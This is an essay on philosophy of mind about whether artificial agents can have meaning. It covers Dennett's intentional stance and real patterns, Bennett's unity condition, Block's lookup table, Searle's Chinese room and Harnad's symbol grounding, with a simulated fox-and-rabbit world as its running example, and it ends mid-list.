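# Whether artificial agents can have meaning, and how the intentional stance relates to physical description

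## The question and the terms it needs

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about rain has it, and so does a street map. Since at least the early 1970s, philosophers have argued over whether a machine's internal states can have it too and, if so, whether those states are about things in their own right or only because people interpret them that way. Philosophers also disagree about how descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals relate to physical descriptions, and whether they capture anything real that physical descriptions leave out. For example, physics can in principle explain every move a chess computer makes, but a human opponent predicts those moves by working out what the computer knows and what it is trying to achieve.

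Both disputes bear on artificial agents. An artificial agent is a built system, physical or simulated, that senses its surroundings and acts on them. This definition leaves open whether the system has a mind.

### The fox and the rabbit

Suppose a programmer writes a small simulated world, a grid of twenty by twenty squares, and puts two programs in it. One is labeled "fox" and the other "rabbit". They take turns, and the fox goes first. The fox can move up to two squares per turn, and the rabbit only one. If the fox lands on the rabbit's square, the simulation deletes the rabbit.

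At bottom, events in this world are changes to numbers in a computer's memory. The four that matter are the fox's column and row and the rabbit's column and row. They start as 2, 5, 6, 5. After one round they are 4, 5, 7, 5, and after another 6, 5, 8, 5. On the third round the first number becomes 8 and the simulation erases the last two. Strictly, even "numbers" is an interpretation, because memory chips hold patterns of electric charge. Someone who knew all the charges, the wiring and the laws of physics could work out each pattern from the one before without knowing that the programs had labels.

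The code allows a different description. The fox's routine compares the two positions and closes the larger gap, horizontal or vertical, by up to two squares. The rabbit's routine makes the same comparison and, if the fox is within five squares, widens the larger gap by one square. Anyone who has read both routines can predict the next values of the four numbers, on any computer, without knowing anything about charge.

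A child watching the screen would say that a fox sees a rabbit and is chasing it because it wants to catch it, and that the rabbit sees the fox and is running away. The child can predict roughly where both will go without having read the code.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett named these three ways of predicting in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he introduced them as strategies that an opponent might try against a chess-playing computer. The physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett thought that this would work for the chess computer in principle but would be hopelessly laborious in practice. People mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they point out that a machine will not respond because it isn't plugged in. The design stance predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that each part will do its job.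 For example, someone can predict that a working typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, whatever alloy the bell is made of. The parts can be large, such as a chess computer's strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or small, such as its transistors and switches.

To take the intentional stance is to treat a system as a rational agent. One ascribes information and goals to it, then asks what action would be most reasonable. In Dennett's example, a mouse sees a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that the mouse will go towards the cheese, without knowing anything about its nerves or training. The prediction requires ascribing both beliefs and desires, since a mouse that believed a cat was at one hole but did not mind cats might do anything.

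Each move away from physical description adds an assumption. The design stance fails if a part malfunctions, and the intentional stance also fails if the parts all work but the design is poor. If a wall stands between the fox and the rabbit, an observer taking the intentional stance would expect the fox to walk around it. But the fox's routine has no instruction for walls, so the fox will push against the wall turn after turn, and the observer could predict this better from the code.

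In his 1971 paper, Dennett calls the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance as a computer's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it. On his definition, calling something an intentional system means only that one can predict and explain it by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the predictions are the same if one speaks instead of "belief-analogues" or an information store. So the success of the child's description of the grid world leaves open whether the fox has beliefs. Dennett later tried to say more than this, arguing that the intentional stance finds real patterns.

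### Intentionality and content

Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives some plain examples of aboutness. The name "Saul Kripke" is about a particular man, the blue stripe on a map of South Bend is about a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, separates the ordinary sense of "intentional", which applies to deliberate actions, from the philosophical sense, which applies to any state that is about something. In the philosophical sense, a belief that a rabbit is near has as much intentionality as an intention to catch one. The object doesn't have to exist. In Allen's example, a person can want to ride a unicorn even though nobody can ride one.

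The content of a state is what it is about together with how it represents that thing as being. Two states can therefore be about the same thing and still differ in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* uses Gottlob Frege's example of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for one planet. Someone who does not know they name the same planet may believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. A cruder version of the problem arises with the fox, because a state of its program might represent a rabbit on column 6, food on column 6, or merely an occupied square. In this world all three descriptions pick out the same square, and the fox's routine would produce the same move on any of them. Saying that the state has a definite content is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that a number in memory changes with the rabbit's position.

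Two things can vary together without either being a mind or part of one. Allen points out that ridges in the sand under shallow water map the direction of the waves, and nobody needs to think of the sea floor as a mind. Content adds the possibility of error. A belief about fire can be mistaken, but smoke cannot, even though it is a sign of fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the truth of a belief depends on its content as well as on the world. On a sunny day, the belief that today is sunny is true, while the belief that today is rainy is false.

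Suppose the programmer now gives the fox a limited field of view and its own copy of the rabbit's position, which updates only while the rabbit is in sight. The rabbit slips behind a wall and keeps moving, but the copy still reads 6, 5. From the intentional stance, the fox heads for an empty square because it mistakenly believes the rabbit is there. From the physical stance, the copy is a stored pattern of charge with a certain cause, and no pattern of charge is false. Anyone who thinks the fox really is mistaken has to explain why the copy is a record of where the rabbit is now rather than where it was when last in view. If it records the latter, it is still correct.

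A system can be wrong without being able to detect its error. Allen considers a stricter test, on which a representation counts as intentional only if the system can tell its content apart from reality. A thermostat fails this test because, if someone twists its metal coil by hand, it switches the furnace exactly as it would if the room had changed temperature. People often pass, as when they reach out to touch something that looks odd. Allen adds an anecdote about male vervet monkeys, which behaved less aggressively toward an infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass. After a few encounters with a one-way mirror that hid the mother, the males spent more time inspecting the mirror than dealing with the infant. Allen acknowledges that the evidence is thin, and he proposes the test as a guide to experiments, not as a definition. A fox with an extra routine that deleted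 the stored position when the fox reached an empty square would arguably pass a crude version of the test.

### Original and derived intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Ink on a page is about something only because people use or interpret it that way, so philosophers say it has derived intentionality. Original intentionality does not depend on anyone else's use or interpretation. Franz Brentano brought the notion of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, and the claim that only mental phenomena have it is usually attributed to him. Speaks introduces the distinction between derived and original intentionality as a way to defend this claim against apparent counterexamples such as maps and fuel gauges. On this defence, their intentionality derives from minds, which alone have the original kind.

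The labels in the grid world are a clear case of derived intentionality. If the programmer replaced "fox" and "rabbit" with "creditor" and "debtor", people would read the screen differently, but the four position numbers would take the same values. The stored pair 6, 5 is harder to classify. It steers the fox whether or not anyone is watching, and perhaps that is enough to make it about the rabbit. Or perhaps "the rabbit's position" is another label that the programmer attached to a memory cell, and it has no meaning within the program.

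Speaks treats whether original intentionality can be explained in other terms as a further question, and reports that most recent philosophers think it can. Jerry Fodor argued that aboutness will surely not appear beside charge and spin on physicists' final list of basic properties, so if it is real, it must consist in something else. Other philosophers, including Dennett, reject any sharp line between original and derived intentionality.

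If someone showed that a computer had original intentionality, it would be natural to say that the computer had a mind, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *intentionality as the mark of the mental*. But we would not have to say so, because if original intentionality consists in certain causal patterns in nature, things without minds might have it too.

### Having content and mattering to the agent

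Writers often confuse two readings of the phrase "meaning for the agent". On the weaker reading, a state has meaning for the agent if its content is fixed without an outside interpreter. The stronger reading adds that what the state is about must matter to the agent. If the fox's stored number is about the rabbit without any help from the programmer or the audience, it has meaning in the weaker sense, but it doesn't follow that anything is at stake for the fox.

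Tyler Burge draws a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intentionality, he objects that philosophers who explain content by biological function confuse accuracy, which is success in representing, with practical success. A rabbit whose sensor places the fox two squares too near is in an inaccurate state, but it escapes because the error makes it run early. Another rabbit might register the fox's position exactly and be too slow to escape.

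Practical success raises the question of whose standard defines it. The programmer could deduct a point for every capture, but that would be the programmer's standard. Capture matters to the rabbit if it is bad by some standard of the rabbit's own. Having states with content does not obviously give the rabbit such a standard, and having such a standard does not obviously require content, since a drought is bad for a tree whether or not any state of the tree is about water. Some of the positions below deliberately link content and mattering, but they need an argument for the link.

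Whether the fox is conscious, so that there is something it is like to be it, is a third question. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, say that for some decades philosophers widely assumed intentionality and consciousness to be independent, and that several have recently challenged this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) sets out the options:

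- Defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory hold that some aboutness consists in conscious experience and that all other aboutness derives from it at least in part.
- Reductive representationalists go the other way and explain consciousness in terms of intentionality.
- Separatists deny that either one grounds the other.

If the phenomenal intentionality theory is right and nothing in the grid world is conscious, the fox's stored number has at most the aboutness that conscious people give it, however well the fox hunts. One might also think that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing.

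The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account shows how sharply others separate these questions. As Allen presents it, a perfect duplicate of a human being that formed by accident might be conscious but have no beliefs, because its states would have no history. Allen also applies the account to African acacia trees. When antelope browse on them, the trees release ethylene, and acacias up to fifty yards downwind respond by raising the tannin in their leaves. The gas would have intentionality on Millikan's criteria, although presumably no acacia has a mind.

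### Five positions

Writers on these questions have taken five main positions. Some concern only content, while others also concern what matters to the agent, so not all of them compete.

- Dennett's view is that a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts it well, because the stance then finds a real pattern, meaning a regularity that allows a description shorter than a list of every detail.
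- John Searle and others hold that a machine's meaning is always borrowed, so that the states of a running program are about things only by courtesy of the people who build and use it.
- Defenders of teleosemantics, which Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, describes as using a biological concept of function to explain representation, hold that content depends on what a state was selected to do.
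- On a fourth view, meaning belongs only to systems that keep themselves in existence, because only for them can things go well or badly.
- On the last, meaning depends on a system's causal structure, that is, on how its states bring one another about.

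## Dennett's view that the intentional stance finds real patterns

Dennett's 1971 definition of an intentional system left open whether such a system really has beliefs. Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, claiming that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to being a believer. On this view, to believe that it is raining is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

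### The intentional strategy

According to Dennett, a predictor who treats something as a rational agent should ascribe to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor works out the beliefs first, then the desires, and then expects the thing to act on those beliefs to further those desires.

Dennett adds rules for ascribing beliefs and desires. The predictor starts by assuming that the system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a room could easily count who wears glasses and who wears trousers, but they usually do not know the ratio because they have no interest in it. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool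 is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. People's basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and the predictor adds desires for whatever they believe will bring these about. The predictor also assumes perfect rationality at first and revises this downward when the system falls short.

Suppose a chess program could take its opponent's knight, but would then lose a rook a few moves later. The opponent ascribes to the program knowledge of the position and the rules, a desire to win and therefore to keep its rook, and enough foresight to notice the danger. He predicts that it will not take the knight. He may not be able to say which move it will make instead, but the strategy still helps him a good deal, because a typical position has very many legal moves and perhaps half a dozen with any merit.

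One can predict that a thermostat will switch the boiler on by ascribing to it the belief that the room is too cold, the desire for a warmer room and the belief that the boiler will warm it. Dennett grants that this credits the device with too much, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so one can safely ascribe only a belief that something is too far one way and a rule for what to do about it.

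He then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold. It buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition rules out some other job the mechanism could have done, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. On this account, there is no magic moment in the progression from thermostat to person. Dennett uses the same reasoning to reject the idea that people have a special original intentionality that machines lack.

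Even if the thermostat qualifies a little, Dennett excludes objects such as a lectern. We could interpret a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and its behaviour would fit exactly. But this interpretation is trivial, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance lets us make predictions we could not otherwise have made.

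### What the Martians would miss

That answer seems to make belief depend on ignorance. An engineer who understands a thermostat can predict what it will do without attributing beliefs to it, and a clever enough engineer could predict people the same way. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this objection by imagining Martians who understand us as well as we understand thermostats. They see only clouds of particles, not brokers or buildings, yet they can calculate next week's closing figure for the Dow Jones index. If people count as believers only because human observers cannot do the physics, then from the Martians' point of view nobody on Earth has beliefs.

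Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer observer's. He replies that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every motion of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. They would still not understand what happened unless they saw that the market would have carried on in much the same way if he had dialled with the other hand, used different words, or had a colleague place the order.

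The Martians could also run the physics for each of these alternatives. They would then have an enormous list of particle motions that all lead to much the same result, but no reasonably short way to say what the items have in common, which is that each is an order for 500 shares.

Dennett also imagines a Martian and a human competing at prediction. Both hear Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that her caller is coming home with the boss within the hour and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate many things to reach it, including how the driver will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the intersection, so her success looks like magic to the Martian.

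Dennett admits that his story about the Martians has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against a human being is already treating her as an agent. He thinks the flaw is instructive because it shows that any beings who observe, predict and communicate have to view themselves as intentional systems. So the Martians might not apply the concepts of belief and desire to us, but they must have those concepts.

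### Real patterns and compression

The reply to Nozick works only if there is a pattern for the Martians to miss, and in 1981 Dennett had no precise account of what makes a pattern real. He supplied one in *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991), using the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A series has a pattern if some description of it is shorter than the series itself, and is random otherwise.

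Dennett's example is a frame of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so the frame shows five black bars. A program then switches some dots at random. The crudest way to send the frame is dot by dot. This "bit map" takes 900 bits, whatever the frame looks like. The alternative is to send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions.

Suppose that nine dots are wrong and that stating the rule and the number of exceptions takes 100 bits. Ten bits can identify any one dot, because ten bits have 1,024 possible values. Listing the nine exceptions takes 90 bits, so the whole description takes 190 bits instead of 900, and the receiver can rebuild the frame exactly.

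If 90 dots are wrong, listing the exceptions one at a time takes 900 bits, so the rule no longer saves anything, even though anyone looking at the frame can still see the bars. A shorter method is possible. There are about 2⁴¹⁸ ways to choose 90 dots out of 900, so if sender and receiver agree on a numbering of them all, the sender can identify the wrong dots with a single 418-bit number. Adding the rule brings the total to 518 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the number is about 895 bits long, and with the rule added the message is longer than the bit map.

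The case of 90 errors shows why Dennett counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can find it. He also rules out shortening the description by giving the frame a name and sending only the name, because a naming system has to cover every possible frame, and there are so many that the names would need 900 bits each.

People often don't need the exact frame, and it may be enough to know that it shows bars with a quarter of the dots wrong, or just that it shows bars. Similarly, a description of behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires leaves out nearly all the detail and gets some of the rest wrong, but people accept the errors because the description takes so little effort to use.

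### Gliders and a chess player in the Game of Life

Dennett's bridge from dots to minds is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each on or off, and a rule that fixes the next state of every cell from its eight neighbours:

- If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell will be on.
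- Otherwise it will be off.

The rule is the whole physics of the Life world. Anyone who applies it patiently can predict everything that will ever happen there, so an observer is in the same position as Nozick's Martians.

Some groups of cells behave in ways worth naming. A glider is a group of five "on" cells that changes shape for four ticks and then reappears one cell further along a diagonal. An eater is a group that can destroy a glider in four ticks and repair itself. Strictly, nothing moves, because cells only switch on and off where they are. But while a bit map of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid holding only one glider takes a million bits per tick, about 24 bits give the glider's position, heading and place in its cycle to a receiver who knows what a glider is. To find out where it will be in 400 ticks, one can apply the rule 400 million times, or divide by four and move the glider 100 cells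 along its diagonal. The second method assumes that nothing gets in the way, so descriptions at this level need words like "usually".

Gliders and eaters can in principle form a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would cover about 10¹³ cells. At one millimetre per cell, the screen would have to be about three kilometres across. Suppose the machine runs a chess program that plays against itself. An observer with no idea what it is would see only flickering dots. An observer who guesses can describe it as a computer with symbols and machine states or, more simply still, as a chess player trying to achieve checkmate. The observer can then predict its next move by working out White's best move in their head, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few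 hundred thousand ticks. The prediction can be wrong if the program plays badly or a stray glider breaks the machine.

The example shows that higher-level descriptions can still be useful when the physics is complete, even in a world where nobody can suspect hidden ingredients. It doesn't by itself show that the chess player has beliefs. That conclusion also requires the 1981 claim that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way, and most of the objections target that claim.

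### Whether beliefs become useful fictions

Instrumentalism is the view that a theory's terms are tools for prediction and need not name anything real. Critics have long called Dennett an instrumentalist about belief. His 1971 paper, in which he writes of treating a system as if it had beliefs, lends some support to the charge. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) still describes the paper's attitude as instrumentalist.

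Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and he reports that two critics objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith took centres of gravity to be useful fictions, Fred Dretske took them to be perfectly real, and each thought that this refuted Dennett. He replies by asking what an abstract object is useful for. Centres of gravity help people describe real forces. "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he ever lost, is just as well defined but has no use. Beliefs pass the same kind of test, while astrology fails it because nobody has got rich by betting on astrological patterns.

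Dennett also argues that patterns of belief can be causes. On his view, a difference is a cause if it makes a testable difference later. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning to the people who see it predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does, and someone could check this by changing the meaning, colour and lettering one at a time.

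Jerry Fodor disagreed because he thought beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, something like sentences in a language of thought. Dennett treats whether the brain contains such structures as a separate empirical question from whether the pattern in behaviour is real. In 1981 he expected some version of the language of thought hypothesis to prove correct, but he thought the pattern would be real either way. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and a brain could likewise conform to the rules of good reasoning without storing them.

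When asked whether his view is realism or instrumentalism, Dennett leaves the labels to anyone who still finds them helpful. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) more usefully separates the question of whether statements like "the animal believes that there is food here" are true from the question of whether there are such items as beliefs. The statements could be true even if the noun "belief" is misleading, much as someone can have a limp without there being a thing, the limp, that he has. Read this way, the later Dennett is a realist about the statements but noncommittal about the items, and the charge that he makes belief a fiction mostly fails.

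### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett sides with Dennett but thinks he attributes wants and thoughts too freely. Chemical explanations of behaviour are deeper and potentially more precise than explanations in terms of wants and thoughts, which raises the question of why anyone should use the latter. Much of what Dennett writes suggests that no justification is necessary, because people are free to take whatever stance they like. Bennett finds this answer too permissive, as it lets people attribute wants and thoughts even to thermostats.

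He proposes a unity condition, which says that concepts of belief and desire are legitimate only where they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus triggers one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal runs, swims, climbs or kills in response to various smells and sounds. These episodes are united only by the fact that the animal does something likely to get it food, so we can't describe the pattern without mentioning food.

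The fox in the grid world fails this test because "It closes the larger gap by up to two squares" describes everything it does without mentioning wanting or catching. A fox that also went around walls, waited at corners and followed tracks would start to pass, because its movements would have less and less in common except that they tended to end with the rabbit caught.

Bennett concedes that Dennett has explained the unifying power of the intentional stance better than anyone, and complains only that he never makes this power a requirement. If he did, Bennett says, he could drop the word "stance", which makes him sound more of a "libertine" about intentionality than he is. The change seems an improvement because it excludes the thermostat based on its behavior, whereas the lectern argument had to rely on what observers already knew.

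Bennett adds that the unity must not be a coincidence. The fact that an animal has run and swum to get food does not by itself justify expecting it to dig for food tomorrow. Bennett says the expectation would be justified if evolution kept the animal's various mechanisms because they fed its ancestors, or if the animal learns from experience what gets it food. The same point applies to a program that has behaved in every test as though it had some goal. Its test record supports predictions about new situations only if something about how the program came to be, or how it learns, explains why its behaviour was organised around that goal.

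### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that no test of behaviour could be enough to establish intelligence. He defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to every possible input even though only one of them is intelligent.

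Block's example is a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its makers have stored every possible hour-long conversation in which one party talks like a sensible person. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that remark and prints the next line. When the person types again, it looks for one that opens with all three lines so far, and so on. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, even though it would pass for a person. But treating it as a person with opinions predicts its replies very well, so on Dennett's account it seems to be a believer.

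*True Believers* does not mention Block, but its argument can be used to reply to him. Dennett says that his criterion only looks shallow, because in practice it severely constrains what a believer can be like inside. Adding ten percent to the number of inputs a system must handle, or to the words it must recognise, can increase its complexity by orders of magnitude. Brains are compact and fast, so they must have some efficient way to represent the world. A rough calculation shows how large Block's table would be by comparison. If the person had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that can talk for an hour must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

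This is a good reason to treat conversation as evidence of the right sort of processing, but it doesn't answer Block's point, which requires only that such a machine be possible. Dennett claimed that predictability is all there is to belief, and that claim has to hold for possible machines as well as practical ones. The compression test doesn't help either, because it applies to the machine's behaviour, which has a short description in terms of beliefs however large the table that produces it. Dennett has to accept that the table would have beliefs or add a condition about what goes on inside.

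Accepting it may be less absurd than it sounds. Bennett considers an animal with rigid links from stimulus to movement, which evolution kept because together they helped its ancestors get food. He doubts that any such animal exists but allows that beliefs and desires could explain its behaviour. The animal is in effect a small lookup table. If beliefs and desires can explain its behaviour, they might also explain that of a conversation table, whose makers chose each line because it made sense. Someone who shares Block's intuition will conclude that Bennett's condition is also too weak.

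### Two patterns in one person

If a belief is whatever the most predictive interpretation includes, two equally predictive interpretations may pose a problem. This is normal for a system as simple as the fox, since a desire for the rabbit and a desire for an occupied square predict the same moves.

Dennett takes a harder case, in which the rivals make different predictions. Brown and Jones have each worked out an interpretation of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and over the years they are right about equally often, though not always on the same occasions. Neither can work out how to improve from the record of hits and misses. Now Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett says that even if she does, that need not show that Brown had the better interpretation. Jones can put his failure down to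 noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

Donald Davidson, whose view of belief is close to Dennett's, compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because the two scales never lead to different predictions, as rival interpretations can. He holds that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact makes one of them the truth about Ella's beliefs. But he thinks such cases are limited, and he uses an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy to explain why. The longer a coded message is, the smaller the chance that two unrelated decodings will both make sense of it. People behave in so many ways that Dennett considers the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations of a person negligible in practice.

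That is plausible for Ella's beliefs taken together, but less reassuring about whether she had formed the intention, which is the question anyone would care about here. Dennett grants that close inspection in her last moments would favour Brown, and that enough earlier detail might have predicted the outcome. He replies that anyone looking that closely would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Someone who thinks that Ella either had or had not formed the intention will say that the closer look would show which was true.

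### Whether agency depends on the observer

Some readers, including some who write about AI safety, take Dennett to have shown that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is an agent. On their reading, calling a program an agent means that treating it as one is our best way of predicting it, and the program stops being an agent, for all practical purposes, once somebody understands its mechanism well enough to predict it better. Dennett's 1971 paper gives this reading some support, since he says there that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it.

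But Dennett meant the story of the Martians to rule out the last step. The Martians have a better method of prediction than we do, and the pattern is there anyway. Dennett says that we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". An observer's interests determine whether to look for a pattern, how many errors to tolerate and, in a case like Ella's, which of two patterns to use, but not how often the predictions come true. Dennett offers no threshold for how much success is enough. On his view agency is a matter of degree, but it does not depend on the observer's opinion.

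A physical system can seem like an agent even when treating it as one does little to predict its behavior. Beim Graben describes an experiment at Argonne National Laboratory in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled into snake-like chains, and a chain that picked up a plastic bead as a head began to swim about and collect loose spheres, growing and speeding up. A science journalist wrote that it looked hungry, and one of the physicists joked about its bad temper. The physics of these swimmers is well understood, but beim Graben argues that people who know it can still take the intentional stance. He concludes that being predictable from that stance is necessary but not sufficient for being a true believer, which is hard to reconcile with Dennett's claim that nothing more is required. Dennett could exclude the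 swimmers without adding a further requirement, since the same journalist called their movements unpredictable, and describing a chain as hungry adds little to the observation that it picks up spheres and then swims faster.

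## The view that a machine's meaning is borrowed, and Dennett's reply

Dennett thinks a system is a believer if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well enough. The philosopher John Searle thinks a machine could give every answer a person who understands would give and still understand nothing. On his view, the machine's meaning is only borrowed from the people who program and use it.

### Searle's Chinese room

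Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, starts from a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't state this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held general information about what happens in restaurants. Searle uses "strong AI" for the claim that such a program literally understands the story. He does not object to "weak AI", which only uses programs as tools for studying the mind.

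Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room, doing a computer program's work by hand. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are background information about restaurants, a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and to them his answers in both languages look equally good. But he understands only the English.

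The argument runs as follows:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran the program would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. The same goes for any other program, because a person could follow its rules without knowing what the symbols stand for.
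6. Brains do produce understanding, and intentionality in general.
7. So brains must do this by some means other than just running a program, and any machine with intentionality must have causal powers equal to the ones that brains use.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's target is functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. He says that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine might think too, perhaps with a different chemistry, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But he argues that the program can't be what makes a machine think, since the same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of stones.

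The argument shows at most that a program alone does not give symbols meaning. This leaves open whether a computer's meaning is always borrowed, because a real computer also has a history and connections to the rest of the world, and its symbols might get their meaning from those.

### The whole system and the robot

The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system that runs the program, and that the understanding may belong to the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He argues that the man then contains the whole system but still doesn't understand Chinese.

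This doesn't follow as directly as Searle suggests, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart weighs about 300 grams, and the man weighs far more. So someone could say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle considers this version and objects that the two systems are not even remotely alike. He says the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggles follow which. A defender of the reply will say that this describes the Chinese system as it looks to the man, and that the dispute is over whether he sees it correctly.

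Searle accuses his critics of begging the question too. He says their only reason for believing in a second understander is that the answers are good, and he designed the example to test whether good answers are enough to show understanding. He adds that this standard would count too many things as understanding. His stomach also processes information at some level of description, so somebody could claim that it understands.

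Dennett's account can answer Searle's stomach example. Treating a stomach as a reader of Chinese doesn't help predict what it does, but treating the system in the room as someone who has read the story predicts its answers very well. If predictive success of that kind is enough for understanding, then the system understands. The room doesn't give an independent reason to reject this criterion, but it is a case where the criterion seems to give the wrong result, as Block's lookup table was. Requiring the right sort of information processing would exclude Block's table, but it wouldn't exclude the room, because Searle's man could carry out any processing that a program can specify.

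Others replied that the computer should be inside a robot, with a camera for seeing and limbs for acting. Searle takes this as a concession that thinking is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the robot's legs, but he does not know this and understands no more than before.

But defenders of the robot reply can say that a symbol is about hamburgers if hamburgers reliably produce it and it guides what the robot does with them, whether or not the man shuffling the symbols knows about this connection. They never claimed that he would learn what the symbols mean. Searle can dismiss their view only by assuming that a state can't be about something unless somebody in the system is in a position to know what it is about. That is a substantial claim about intentionality, and his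 example doesn't establish it.

Searle grants that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would reasonably credit it with intentionality until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Dennett told his story about the Martians to rule out withdrawing that credit for this kind of reason. Searle could answer that fully explaining a brain would reveal the causal powers that produce intentionality, while fully explaining a computer would reveal only a program. But he does not say what those powers are, so nobody can check whether a particular machine has them.

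He also points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. The comparison supports his argument only if understanding is like rain in this respect. It may instead be like playing chess, which a program does when it simulates a chess player.

### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad accepts Searle's argument but turns it into a problem that engineers might solve. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, with explicit rules for combining them by shape alone, that people can systematically interpret as meaning something. But the interpretation comes from the people, as it does with the words in a book. The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols could have meaning within the system itself.

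Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word in other Chinese words. The entry for "zebra" leads to the words for "horse" and "stripes", their entries lead to more words, and the reader never reaches an actual animal. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be hard but perhaps not impossible, since people have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on another language and their knowledge of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a *first* language would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thinks a machine that only manipulates symbols is in this position. He holds that adding all of Chinese literature would not help, a claim that bears on language models.

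The usual answer was that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad thinks this hides nearly all of the work, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of what a mind has to do. He proposes building meaning up from the senses:

- The system keeps analog copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. By comparing copies it can judge how alike two things are.
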